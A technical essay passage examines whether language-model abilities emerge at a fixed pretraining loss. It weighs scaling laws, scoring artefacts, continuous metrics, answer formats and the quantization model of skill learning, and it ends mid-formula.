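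Du and colleagues' formula permits either a jump or a kink. The score jumps if f(L) is well above zero when the loss first drops below η, but only begins to climb if f starts from zero. Their measured scores rise gradually as the loss falls below 2.2, so "kink" describes them better. The same results look like a jump mostly when there are only a few widely spaced models.

Changing the axis can make a smooth curve look kinked, even though it is still smooth. In *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2* (Mind Matters, 2023), the economist Gary Smith criticizes the 2022 plots for putting the number of parameters on a logarithmic axis. In his first example, a score rises by half a point per billion parameters, so it is 0.05 at 100 million parameters, 0.5 at a billion, 5 at 10 billion and 50 at 100 billion. On a logarithmic axis the score looks flat for a long stretch and then shoots up, although on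 a linear axis a straight line through the first two points would have predicted the last. In his second example, the curve levels off so that accuracy can't exceed 100%. It too seems to shoot up above 10 billion parameters, even though each added billion contributes less than the one before.

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 work, replies to this kind of criticism in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He replotted the arithmetic results on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also argues that a logarithmic axis is reasonable because developers increase model size by multiples. The PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Smith accepts that both kinds of plot are sensible, and the disagreement is about whether small models' scores help predict those of large ones. They do in Smith's examples, but if scores are truly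 at chance until the threshold, they can't help predict the jump on any axis.

Plotting performance against loss can produce the same illusion. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) considers a task that succeeds only if several coins all come up heads, and plots success against both the probability of heads and its logarithm, which is the negative of the loss on each coin. With ten coins and a loss of *ℓ* on each, the probability of success is *e*^(−10*ℓ*). That is 0.1% at a loss of 0.69, 11% at 0.22 and 60% at 0.05. The curve has no kink, but a researcher with a few noisy measurements could easily draw one. Plots like those of Du and colleagues are therefore better evidence that performance starts to rise at the same loss in models of different sizes than that the rise is sharp.

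### How steep the rise looks

Although a change of axis preserves kinks, it can make the rise after a kink look much steeper or gentler. Consider a developer who always divides compute between size and data in the best way. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)), where C is compute. Inserting these into A/N^α and B/D^β makes both terms shrink at the same rate, so the excess loss, L − E, is proportional to

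C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

Equal distances on the loss axis correspond to very different increases in compute. Lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 nats reduces the excess from 0.51 to 0.31, which multiplies the required compute by (0.51/0.31)^(1/0.154), or about 26. Lowering it from 2.0 to 1.8 reduces the excess from 0.31 to 0.11 and multiplies the required compute by about 850.

| Fall in loss | Compute multiplied by (Hoffmann) | Compute multiplied by (Besiroglu refit) | Compute multiplied by (Dolma-3 fit) |
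|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 to 2.4 | 5 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 2.4 to 2.2 | 9 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 2.2 to 2.0 | 26 | 63 | 4.8 |
| 2.0 to 1.8 | 850 | Impossible | 8.5 |

A score that climbs steeply as loss falls can climb slowly as compute grows. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points for every 0.1 nats that loss falls below 2.2. Plotted against loss, this is a steep straight line. With the original Hoffmann coefficients, the first tenfold increase in compute after the threshold adds 15 points, the second 11 and the third 7. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve therefore turns upwards at the threshold and then gradually flattens. Doubling compute at the threshold would add about 5 points, which is probably too small a gain to look like a sudden new ability.

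Plotting performance against loss instead of model size can make a jump look steeper, as with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance on it with one solved example in the prompt, while PaLM improved markedly between 62 and 540 billion parameters. The formula predicts that this ninefold increase in size lowered PaLM's loss by only about 0.045 nats. The improvement would therefore look almost vertical on a loss axis, though it spans nearly a power of ten on a logarithmic size axis.

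Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned image-generating models to classify pictures and found that classification error kept falling smoothly with model size even as the generative loss levelled off. Near the minimum loss, small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in usefulness, so any test that is still improving will tend to look abrupt when plotted against loss.

The exact multiples deserve little confidence, as the table shows. They depend mostly on E, the irreducible loss, because the compute needed for further progress grows without limit as the loss approaches E. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E at 1.82, which makes a loss of 1.8 unreachable on that corpus. The estimate for Dolma-3 is 1.35, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6, and at that value the same fall takes less than nine times the compute. The figure of 850 is also an extrapolation, since the colour scale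 in the plot from which Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the original data stops at a loss of 2.0. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the runs in the Hoffmann data that used less compute and tested it on those that used more, and the formula's predictions became worse as the gap in compute widened. But the argument about steepness requires only that each further 0.2 nats take more compute than the last, which is true in every version of the formula.

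### Removed or relocated

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, distinguish two features that make emergent abilities intriguing, their sharpness and their unpredictability. The unpredictability can concern which models have an ability or when it will arrive. Loss explains some of these three features much better than others.

It is less surprising that a smaller model can outperform a larger one when performance is plotted against loss, because size is only one of the things that lower loss. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. PaLM's reported compute implies that it saw about 780 billion tokens, against 300 billion for GPT-3, and the formula predicts a slightly lower loss for PaLM, 1.97 against 2.00.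 The refitted coefficients shrink this gap to about 0.01 nats, so predicted loss can't fully explain the results. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and a different way of encoding digits as possible reasons.

Researchers still can't predict when the jump will first occur, because they don't know η in advance. Using loss is still progress, because a single number replaces a separate critical size for every token count. Once one model has crossed the threshold, the scaling law gives the point at which models of other sizes should cross it. Finding η takes a lot of compute even with a small model, since in the example a model of any size needs at least 4.3 × 10^21 FLOPs to reach a loss of 2.2. A developer with half that much compute could reach only about 2.26, where the score would still be at chance. Wei similarly notes from experience that some of GPT-4's losses were predictable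 from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours can't be predicted even from models with half the compute.

Replacing model size with loss neither removes nor explains the abruptness. Any kink in the curve remains, and how steep the curve looks after it depends on the axis. It therefore makes little sense to ask how suddenly an ability appears without specifying a unit, such as "per nat" or "per doubling of compute". Compute is the more relevant measure for someone planning a training run, since it is what they pay for, while loss is better for comparing existing models.

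Replacing size with loss also changes the kind of explanation. Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens, and loss results from those choices. A size threshold seemed to give developers a model size to aim for, whereas a loss threshold relates two measurements of a trained model, how well it predicts text and how well it does on a test. This relation may be reliable even if loss doesn't cause the ability.

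### Whether the definition is informative

Du and colleagues' verbal definition fits every ability that a model learns. The size-based definition has the same defect. Wei concedes that most tasks meet it "in an uninteresting way", because a model with one or two parameters would perform at random. He mentions the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion to specify the model size from which an ability's absence counts, but doubts that many people are troubled by the problem. The defect matters more for the loss-based definition, because every training run starts at a very high loss and passes through the whole range.

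The mathematical version of the definition is stricter because it requires normalized performance to be exactly zero at every loss above η, which measurements can contradict. Without this requirement, "emergent" would mean only that a model improves with training.

A flat stretch is more informative the more progress it covers, and compute is a natural measure of that progress. With the Hoffmann coefficients, a score that stays at chance while loss falls from 2.6 to 2.2 has not improved despite a 43-fold increase in compute. A fall from 2.25 to 2.2 takes less than a twofold increase, so a flat score over that range would not be surprising. The plateaus in Du and colleagues' results are interesting because scores on eight other tests were rising at the same time, so the models were clearly learning something useful. A better definition would include the loss at which the flat stretch begins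 as well as the loss at which it ends.

For complexity scientists who look for a new, simpler mechanism inside the network, even a long plateau followed by a kink would not count as emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses fluid dynamics as its main example of emergence. Fluid dynamics describes a liquid by its bulk properties without tracking each molecule, and it requires no sudden change. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard and conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They add that most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue have not been tested against that standard.

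This is partly a dispute about a word, and Du and colleagues can use it differently. But the objection matters in practice, because two abilities could have identical curves against loss, one because the network had formed a new general procedure and the other because it had gradually memorized enough facts to pass. Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell these cases apart, whichever quantity they put on the horizontal axis.

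## Whether the threshold comes from the way tests are scored

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that most emergent abilities result from the researcher's choice of score. They say a model's outputs improve steadily as it grows, but a harsh scoring rule turns this improvement into a flat stretch followed by a jump. They made the argument about model size, but it applies equally to loss, because a kink created by the scoring rule remains when loss replaces size on the horizontal axis. If they are right, the threshold near a loss of 2.2 comes from the tests rather than the models.

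### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the model earns a point only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
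| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising the chance per token from 50% to 70% removes two of the five errors but adds less than 3 points to the score, while raising it from 70% to 90% removes two more and adds 32 points. The middle column improves at a constant rate. It is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the model's answer.

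To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters. The chance of getting a token right is *e* raised to minus that loss, so it also changes smoothly. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but the calculated curves resemble the published jumps even though the calculation contains no threshold. They also blame the jumps on tests with too few questions to detect a low success rate, and on having too few large models to fill in the steep part of the curve.

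"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether scoring causes the jumps, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size, but performance improved smoothly when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance. When they still scored by accuracy but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks, whose abilities nobody had considered emergent, by choosing a strict enough score.

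Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of BIG-Bench is less convincing. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under one of two scores, exact match with the target text or the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores. They also looked for jumps by dividing the range of a model family's scores by the typical step from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues object that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a value of only 8.5 on this measure, too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump.

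Multiple-choice questions are also scored all-or-nothing, because the model earns a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 20% to 34% while a wrong option stays at 35%, the model still earns nothing. But this scoring alone can't keep an average over thousands of questions flat. The correct option would become the most probable one at a different loss on each question, so the average should rise gradually if the model is learning. It would stay flat only if the model began answering most questions correctly at about the same loss. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger for long free-form answers, such as those in GSM8K, than for MMLU.

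### Continuous metrics on MMLU and C-Eval

Du and colleagues responded by rescoring their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The correct-choice probability is the average probability that a model assigns to the correct option. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), summed over the options and averaged over the questions, so a lower score is better. On both metrics, the models beat guessing only after the pretraining loss had fallen to about the same threshold as for accuracy.

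The Brier score did start to improve at higher losses, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues. Du and colleagues reply that a falling Brier score need not mean that a model has learned anything about the questions. The correct answers in MMLU are spread evenly over the four letters, so consider two models that ignore the question:

- One always gives option A a probability of 100%. On a quarter of the questions this is right and scores 0. On the others, it scores 1 for the probability it wrongly gave to A and 1 for the probability it failed to give to the correct option. The average is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.
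- The other gives each option 25%. On every question it scores 0.75² for the correct option and 3 × 0.25² for the three wrong ones, which adds up to 0.75.

A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues conclude that only a score below 0.75 counts as an improvement on the task, and their models reached such scores only near the threshold.

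This seems right, and the correct-choice probability supports it even more strongly. Both models in the example have a correct-choice probability of exactly 25%. Any other model that ignores the question also gets 25%, as long as its probabilities for the four options add up to 100%, because each letter is correct equally often. The metric also has no cut-off that could hide small gains. If it stays at 25%, the model gives the correct option no more probability, on average, than a wrong one.

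Du and colleagues also reinterpret a result from Schaeffer and colleagues. On four BIG-Bench tasks, with two, two, four and five options, the accuracy of the LaMDA models had jumped while their Brier scores improved smoothly. Du and colleagues suspect that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options, since the smallest model's score on one task would otherwise be implausibly good. Guessing would then score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. If so, the smooth curves mostly show models improving from worse than guessing towards the level of guessing. The argument is plausible but depends on an inference about how the published scores were calculated.

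Wu and Lo (2024) provide independent evidence in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested 56 open models from about 20 families using a continuous metric, a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. On this metric, MMLU performance was still flat at first and then rose sharply with compute, as did performance on a multiple-choice arithmetic test. On a test of Persian questions, however, accuracy jumped but the continuous metric rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation thus works for some multiple-choice tests but apparently not for MMLU.

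Abrupt changes don't always disappear when researchers stop relying on test scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* responded to Schaeffer and colleagues' call for continuous measures of what happens inside a network, and still found discontinuous changes.

### When every option becomes more likely

Xia and colleagues found that in the OPT models, the perplexity of the correct options in BIG-Bench questions fell steadily, even on tasks where accuracy rose late. This seemed to be further support for the view that emergence is an artefact of scoring, but Du and colleagues object that perplexity is the wrong quantity to measure. Answering a multiple-choice question requires telling the correct option from the wrong ones, and a model can assign a higher probability to all of them at once. If the probability of every option rises from 1% to 4%, the perplexity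 of the correct option falls by a factor of four, but accuracy stays at chance.

Xia and colleagues observed this in their data. Averaged over 74 tasks, the perplexity of both correct and incorrect options fell as models grew. Larger models even assigned lower perplexity to sequences of random tokens than smaller models did, probably because they adapt better to whatever text precedes a token. A fall in the correct option's perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify the right answer.

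The researchers then compared 12 tasks on which accuracy rose steadily with 6 on which it rose suddenly. On the 6 sudden tasks, accuracy climbed steeply once validation perplexity fell below 8, which is a loss of about 2.1 nats. At the same point, the gap between the perplexities of correct and incorrect options began to widen in the two largest models. The gap is a continuous measure, so the fact that it widened late supports Du and colleagues. The similarity between 2.1 and 2.2 nats means little, because the training text differed.

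Xia and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they asked a different question. They looked at tasks on which performance seems to improve suddenly with size when only the final models are compared. They found that performance on these tasks improves continuously during training when it is measured at many checkpoints. This is good evidence against a true jump, but not against a kink like the one in Du and colleagues' results.

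### Whether the mathematics threshold is a limit of resolution

Du and colleagues used continuous metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams. For GSM8K and its Chinese translation, they report only the share of exactly correct final answers, the kind of score that Schaeffer and colleagues' argument fits best. They therefore leave that argument unanswered for half of the evidence for a common threshold.

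GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the lowest score above zero is 0.08%. A model that solves such problems 0.05% of the time will more often than not get none of them right, and so will a model that solves them 0.001% of the time. The answers also contain many tokens, because the model writes out its reasoning. Suppose a solution requires 100 correct tokens. Raising the chance of getting each one right from 90% to 95% multiplies the success rate by more than 200, from 0.003% to 0.6%. On GSM8K, the score would rise from zero correct answers to about eight.

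The apparent threshold would then depend on the number of questions in the test, not on a change in the model. In the example with ten-token answers, a model averages one correct answer on a test of 100 questions when its loss is 0.46 nats per answer token, and one on a test of 10,000 questions when its loss is 0.92 nats.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a way to measure such low success rates without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer the same question repeatedly, choosing tokens with some randomness, until it has produced a fixed number of correct answers, usually one or two. The estimated success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. If the second correct answer comes on the 40,000th attempt, the estimate is 2/40,000, or 0.005%. The researchers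 stopped after about 100,000 attempts if the model was still failing.

They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and other text. On tasks where ordinary scoring gave the small models zero, PassUntil measured success rates of around 0.001%, and these rose steadily with model size. One of the tasks was guessing a film's title from a string of emoji, a standard example of an emergent ability. The success rates closely followed the formula

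success rate = exp(−c/N^α)

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants fitted for each task. This is the same curve that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained by multiplying the probabilities of individual tokens. Hu and colleagues fitted it to individual questions, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and the loss on the correct answers to help with the hardest questions. They then predicted the success rates of the largest model.

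| Task | Training text | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | Mixture | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates | Mixture | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Films from emoji | Mixture | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues emphasize is the smallest of four and is probably partly due to luck. But even the worst prediction is impressive for a task on which the smaller models appear to have no ability. Du and colleagues' formula puts performance at exactly zero until the loss reaches the threshold, so taken literally, it is wrong for tasks like these.

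Some curves did not follow the formula even with better resolution. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which models must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the success rate accelerated with model size more than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models still had no successes after 100,000 attempts. They prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain, so growth slows relative to the formula. They propose instead that a model contains several mechanisms for a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. The evidence for this is thin because each task had only 20 questions and they tested the idea only by fitting curves.

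Hu and colleagues' main experiments don't include GSM8K, so we don't know whether its threshold would survive. One reason to doubt it is that GSM8K answers are long and scored all-or-nothing, which can make a smooth improvement look like a kink. Another is that loss and score have a stronger rank correlation on GSM8K than on MMLU, which suggests that many GSM8K scores were already rising slightly where the curve looks flat.

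Applying PassUntil to GSM8K would not be straightforward, however, because the method only works if guessing scores zero. Lucky guesses can score 2.6% on GSM8K, and repeated sampling would count them as successes. Hu and colleagues had the same problem with films whose titles are common words, such as "It", and removed them from the test. For GSM8K, researchers could measure how often a model's answers to one problem happen to match the solution to another and subtract that rate. PassUntil can't help with MMLU, because guessing succeeds 25% of the time, which would hide any tiny improvement.

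### Learning to answer with a letter

On MMLU, the correct-choice probability rules out a hidden gain in the probability of the correct letter, but a model might still know the answer and be unable to connect it to the letter. For example, a question might ask what the Earth's core is mainly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options after the letters A to D, and the model has to predict the letter B. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the four words as continuations. The cloze format is closer to what the model does in pretraining.

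In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MMLU in both the lettered and cloze formats throughout its training. Lettered scores were at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while cloze scores were already clearly above it. The lettered scores then rose and overtook the cloze scores, which levelled off. The cloze scores indicate that the model had some knowledge of MMLU's 57 subjects well before the lettered scores rose, although the lettered scores alone would make it seem to have acquired that knowledge suddenly.

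The published Hoffmann formula gives a loss of about 2.1 for a model of this size trained on 400 billion tokens. That is close to Du and colleagues' threshold, but the match may be a coincidence.

The difference between formats is just as clear with Pythia. Du and colleagues report that its largest model doesn't beat chance on MMLU, but in the cloze format Gu and colleagues measured 31.1% for the version with 1 billion parameters and 37.7% for the one with about 7 billion. Some of this accuracy may not reflect knowledge, because a model could give correct options higher probability for their wording alone. But that would not easily explain why the larger model scored so much higher.

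The pattern also appears on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions. The weakest 8 of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested scored close to chance with letters but above chance in the cloze format. Strong models do better with letters. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with them and 69.0% without, partly because the cloze format works badly for options such as "none of the above". Size alone doesn't determine when a model can use letters. On MMLU, StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, did better in the lettered format, whereas several models with 7 billion did better in the cloze format.

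*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) studies the problem more generally, using an idea from developmental psychology. A young child may fail a test because of something it requires besides the ability in question, such as understanding an instruction. Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities in language models. For grammar, the demanding version asked a model to reply "1" or "2" to indicate which of two sentences was more grammatical. The simpler version checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. Across four abilities, models did worse on the demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Hu and Frank didn't test MMLU, but replying with a number is much like replying with a letter.

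This could explain why Snell and colleagues found nearly the same threshold for MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which test very different things. All three require the model to choose from a fixed set of answers. If the threshold marks when a model learns to do that, it should be nearly the same for all three and different for GSM8K, which has no answer options. That is what they found. It could also explain why a little fine-tuning on a task made scores start to rise at higher losses, since fine-tuning can quickly teach a format.

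RACE could be a counterexample to the format explanation, since its prompts are similar to MMLU's but its performance curve has no flat stretch. Du and colleagues don't specify how they scored the options. If the models answered RACE questions with letters, they could use the format at losses well above 2.2, so the format can't explain the MMLU threshold. If the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the full answers, the format explanation predicts the difference between the two tests. Rescoring their MMLU checkpoints in the cloze format would show whether the answer format causes the threshold, and seems the most useful follow-up experiment.

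Even if the format explanation is correct, the threshold is not a mirage in Schaeffer and colleagues' sense. A model that can match an answer to its letter has an ability it previously lacked, which may well appear at a particular loss. But that ability is much narrower than the exam knowledge MMLU is supposed to measure.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An average can also stay flat because changes in opposite directions cancel out. To check for this, Wu and Lo divided the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten equal groups by difficulty and plotted performance on each group against training compute. They measured a question's difficulty by the average score, on their variant of the Brier score, of all models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the point where MMLU accuracy begins to rise sharply.

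On the easiest questions, performance first improved with compute, then got worse, and then improved steadily. On the hardest questions it first got worse and then improved. The two trends roughly cancelled at first, so average performance stayed flat until about the point where performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, sometimes much weaker, on five BIG-Bench tasks with emergent abilities, and they use the trends to forecast when accuracy will take off.

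These changes can be large on individual questions. Asked which of four things is made from cacao seeds, Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave "chocolate" probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32%. Asked whether it is morally wrong to play tic-tac-toe while one's parents sleep, or to go down an empty slide, the same models gave the correct answer, that neither is wrong, probabilities of 48%, 6% and 29%. All three were trained on the same data in the same order, so only their size differed.

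Wu and Lo attribute mistakes on the hard questions by models below the take-off point to distraction. One question is in which direction heat doesn't flow, and these models tended to answer as if the "doesn't" weren't there. On average, they gave a probability of 29% to an answer that would be right without the negation and only 18% to the correct one. A model that has learned to associate heat with the right physics, but not yet to handle negation, does worse than random guessing. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest that medium-sized models overfit before larger ones learn to generalize. This is less convincing, since language models are usually trained on most of their text only once and have little opportunity to overfit.

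There is also a simpler explanation for the cancellation. Suppose that models below the take-off point have learned nothing about the answers, but that medium-sized ones guess more confidently than the smallest. Wu and Lo's method would classify questions as easy where those guesses happened to be right and scored well, and as hard where they were wrong. As model size increased, performance would rise and then fall on the easy questions and do the reverse on the hard ones, without any learning. The two trends would then result from sorting the questions by how well the guesses turned out, and would not explain why the average is flat.

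Wu and Lo found no such pattern on ARC and HellaSwag, where accuracy improves steadily. This fits both explanations, because models make real progress on those tests from early on. When they used plain accuracy instead of their continuous metric, the rise and fall on the easiest questions remained, but accuracy on the hardest fell to almost zero and stayed there. Wu and Lo attribute this to distracting questions, but a group made up of the questions that models answered worst would have low accuracy in any case. The examples with negation are evidence of distraction, though a few chosen questions can't show how common it is. Ranking the questions with half of the models and plotting the results of the other half would remove the effect of chance guesses, and shuffling the options would remove the effect of any preference for particular letters that the models share.

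## Why average loss could decide when an ability appears

Success on a test depends on task loss, but pretraining loss is an average over all text, and most abilities matter for only a small share of tokens. Suppose 0.1% of tokens require multiplication, and learning to multiply cuts a model's loss on those tokens by 2.5 nats. The probability the model gives to the right token might rise from 8% to 97%, but its average loss would fall by only 0.001 × 2.5 = 0.0025 nats. By the Hoffmann formula, a model with a loss of 2.2 could get the same reduction, spread over all kinds of text, from about 3% more compute.

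Two models can have nearly the same pretraining loss even though only one can multiply. Average loss can therefore decide when an ability appears only if models with the same average also have similar losses on each kind of text.

Du and colleagues say little about why an ability should appear at a particular average loss. They compare their thresholds to grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new examples rises from chance to near-perfect, sometimes long after it has memorized its training examples. A language model might similarly have learned one pattern well, such as addition, while still predicting the whole corpus poorly. This could explain why an ability appears late and suddenly, but not why it appears at the same average loss in models of different sizes.

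### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation that covers both. They make three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it.
2. Some skills reduce loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
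3. The frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law. The *k*-th most common skill helps with a share p_k of tokens, which is proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on such tokens from *b* to *a*. A network that has learned the first *n* skills has a loss of *a* on the tokens that need them and *b* on all the others, so its average loss is

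L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Approximating the sum by an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. The excess loss, L_n − a, therefore falls as n^(−α). This is a smooth power law, although the network acquires each skill in a single step.

Under this formula, model size and the number of training tokens affect loss only through *n*, the number of skills learned. If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/C skills. If every skill takes τ examples to learn, a model needs τ/p_k tokens to learn the *k*-th. A small model may stop learning skills because it lacks parameters, and a large one because it lacks data, but if both stop after *n* skills, they have the same skills and the same loss. The *k*-th skill therefore appears at the loss L_k in every model, which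 implies both the single-curve claim and the threshold claim.

Suppose α is 0.083, the exponent Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, and learning a skill lowers the loss on the tokens that depend on it from 3.7 to 1.7 nats.

| Rank of the skill | Tokens that need it | Loss at which it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 150 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 2.78 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3.3 million | 2.43 |
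| 10 million | 1 in 480 million | 2.20 |

Learning the ten-millionth skill lowers the average loss by only about four billionths of a nat. The skill appears at a loss of 2.20 because learning the earlier skills has already brought the loss down to that level. In this theory, loss measures how far down the list of skills a model has got, so it can be used to predict when a skill will appear even if learning that skill barely changes the loss.

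Models can't do a task that requires several skills until they have learned the last of them. If a problem needs the skills ranked 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million, models fail at it until the loss reaches 2.20. Scores on a test improve gradually if its questions need different skills from across the list. Michaud and colleagues use this difference to explain why some tasks improve smoothly with scale and others suddenly. It also fits the tests in this debate fairly well. Each TriviaQA question needs its own fact, whereas every MMLU question in the lettered format needs the ability to connect an answer to its letter.

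The evidence for the theory is strongest in an artificial setting. The researchers trained small networks on 500 puzzles at once, with frequencies that followed a power law. For each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent puzzles, while the average loss fell smoothly. The results were noisier when the researchers varied the size of the network than when they varied the amount of data. They suspect that a network's random initial weights influence which puzzles it learns, so the order may not be fixed even in this setting.

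The evidence from language is less clear-cut. When Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size, it sometimes dropped at one particular size but more often improved at several. This fits their theory if most tokens depend on many skills, but they admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They say that their riskiest assumption is probably that what a model learns is discrete. Some attention patterns form abruptly during training, but that doesn't show that everything a model learns is discrete.

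They also searched for skills in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how learning from each would change the model's parameters. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a number sequence. The theory predicts that group size falls as a power of rank, with an exponent of about −1.08, and they measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

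*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps. The theory predicts an exponent of α/(α+1), so the Hoffmann exponent of 0.34 for model size implies 0.25 for data, but the fitted value is 0.28. With the refitted coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, the gap is larger, with a predicted value of 0.26 and a fitted value of 0.37. This is a problem for the theory's account of how quickly models learn, but the fixed thresholds depend on the order in which models learn skills.

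### Whether models learn in the same order

If two models learn skills in different orders, they can reach the same loss with different abilities. This could happen between architectures or between sizes of one architecture. Suppose a common skill takes up many parameters. A large model would learn it early, while a small one might do better to use its limited space for several rarer skills that each need fewer parameters. This tradeoff can't arise in the quantization model, where all skills are assumed to take up the same space.

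Liu and colleagues tested whether models learn tasks in the same order, using models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 53 simple tasks and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "write" into "writing" and then into capitals. For each model, they recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy on a task passed 80%, then compared the orders between 45 pairs of models. The rank correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first, and multistep arithmetic and reasoning late.

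This is good evidence for a broadly shared order, even across models trained on different data, but the details fit the quantization model less well. The order for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model was closer to that of Pythia-1.4B, from another family with different training data, than to that of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 (0.92 against 0.72). If frequency in the training data decided the order, one would expect the two OLMo-2 models to match more closely. The scoring may explain part of this, because tasks that a model never learns tie for last place, and two small models will tend to fail on the same tasks.

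The agreement also depends on how one defines when an ability appears. It dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues used a fraction of each model's best score instead of a fixed accuracy. They argue that a weak model can reach that fraction without being any good at the task, which seems a reasonable defence of using a fixed accuracy.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components, as the quantization model predicts. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3. Those 3 cases all involved picking out the first letter of a word, which may have been harder as a separate test than as a step in a longer one.

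### Theories without a sharp threshold

Other theories connect loss to ability without assuming discrete skills. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, consider classification tasks that one can turn into sentence completion. For instance, one can classify a film review by adding "This movie is" to the end and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word.

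Their theorem assumes that a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities, with no weight larger than B, would solve the task with a classification loss of at most τ. If the probabilities come from a language model instead, then

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

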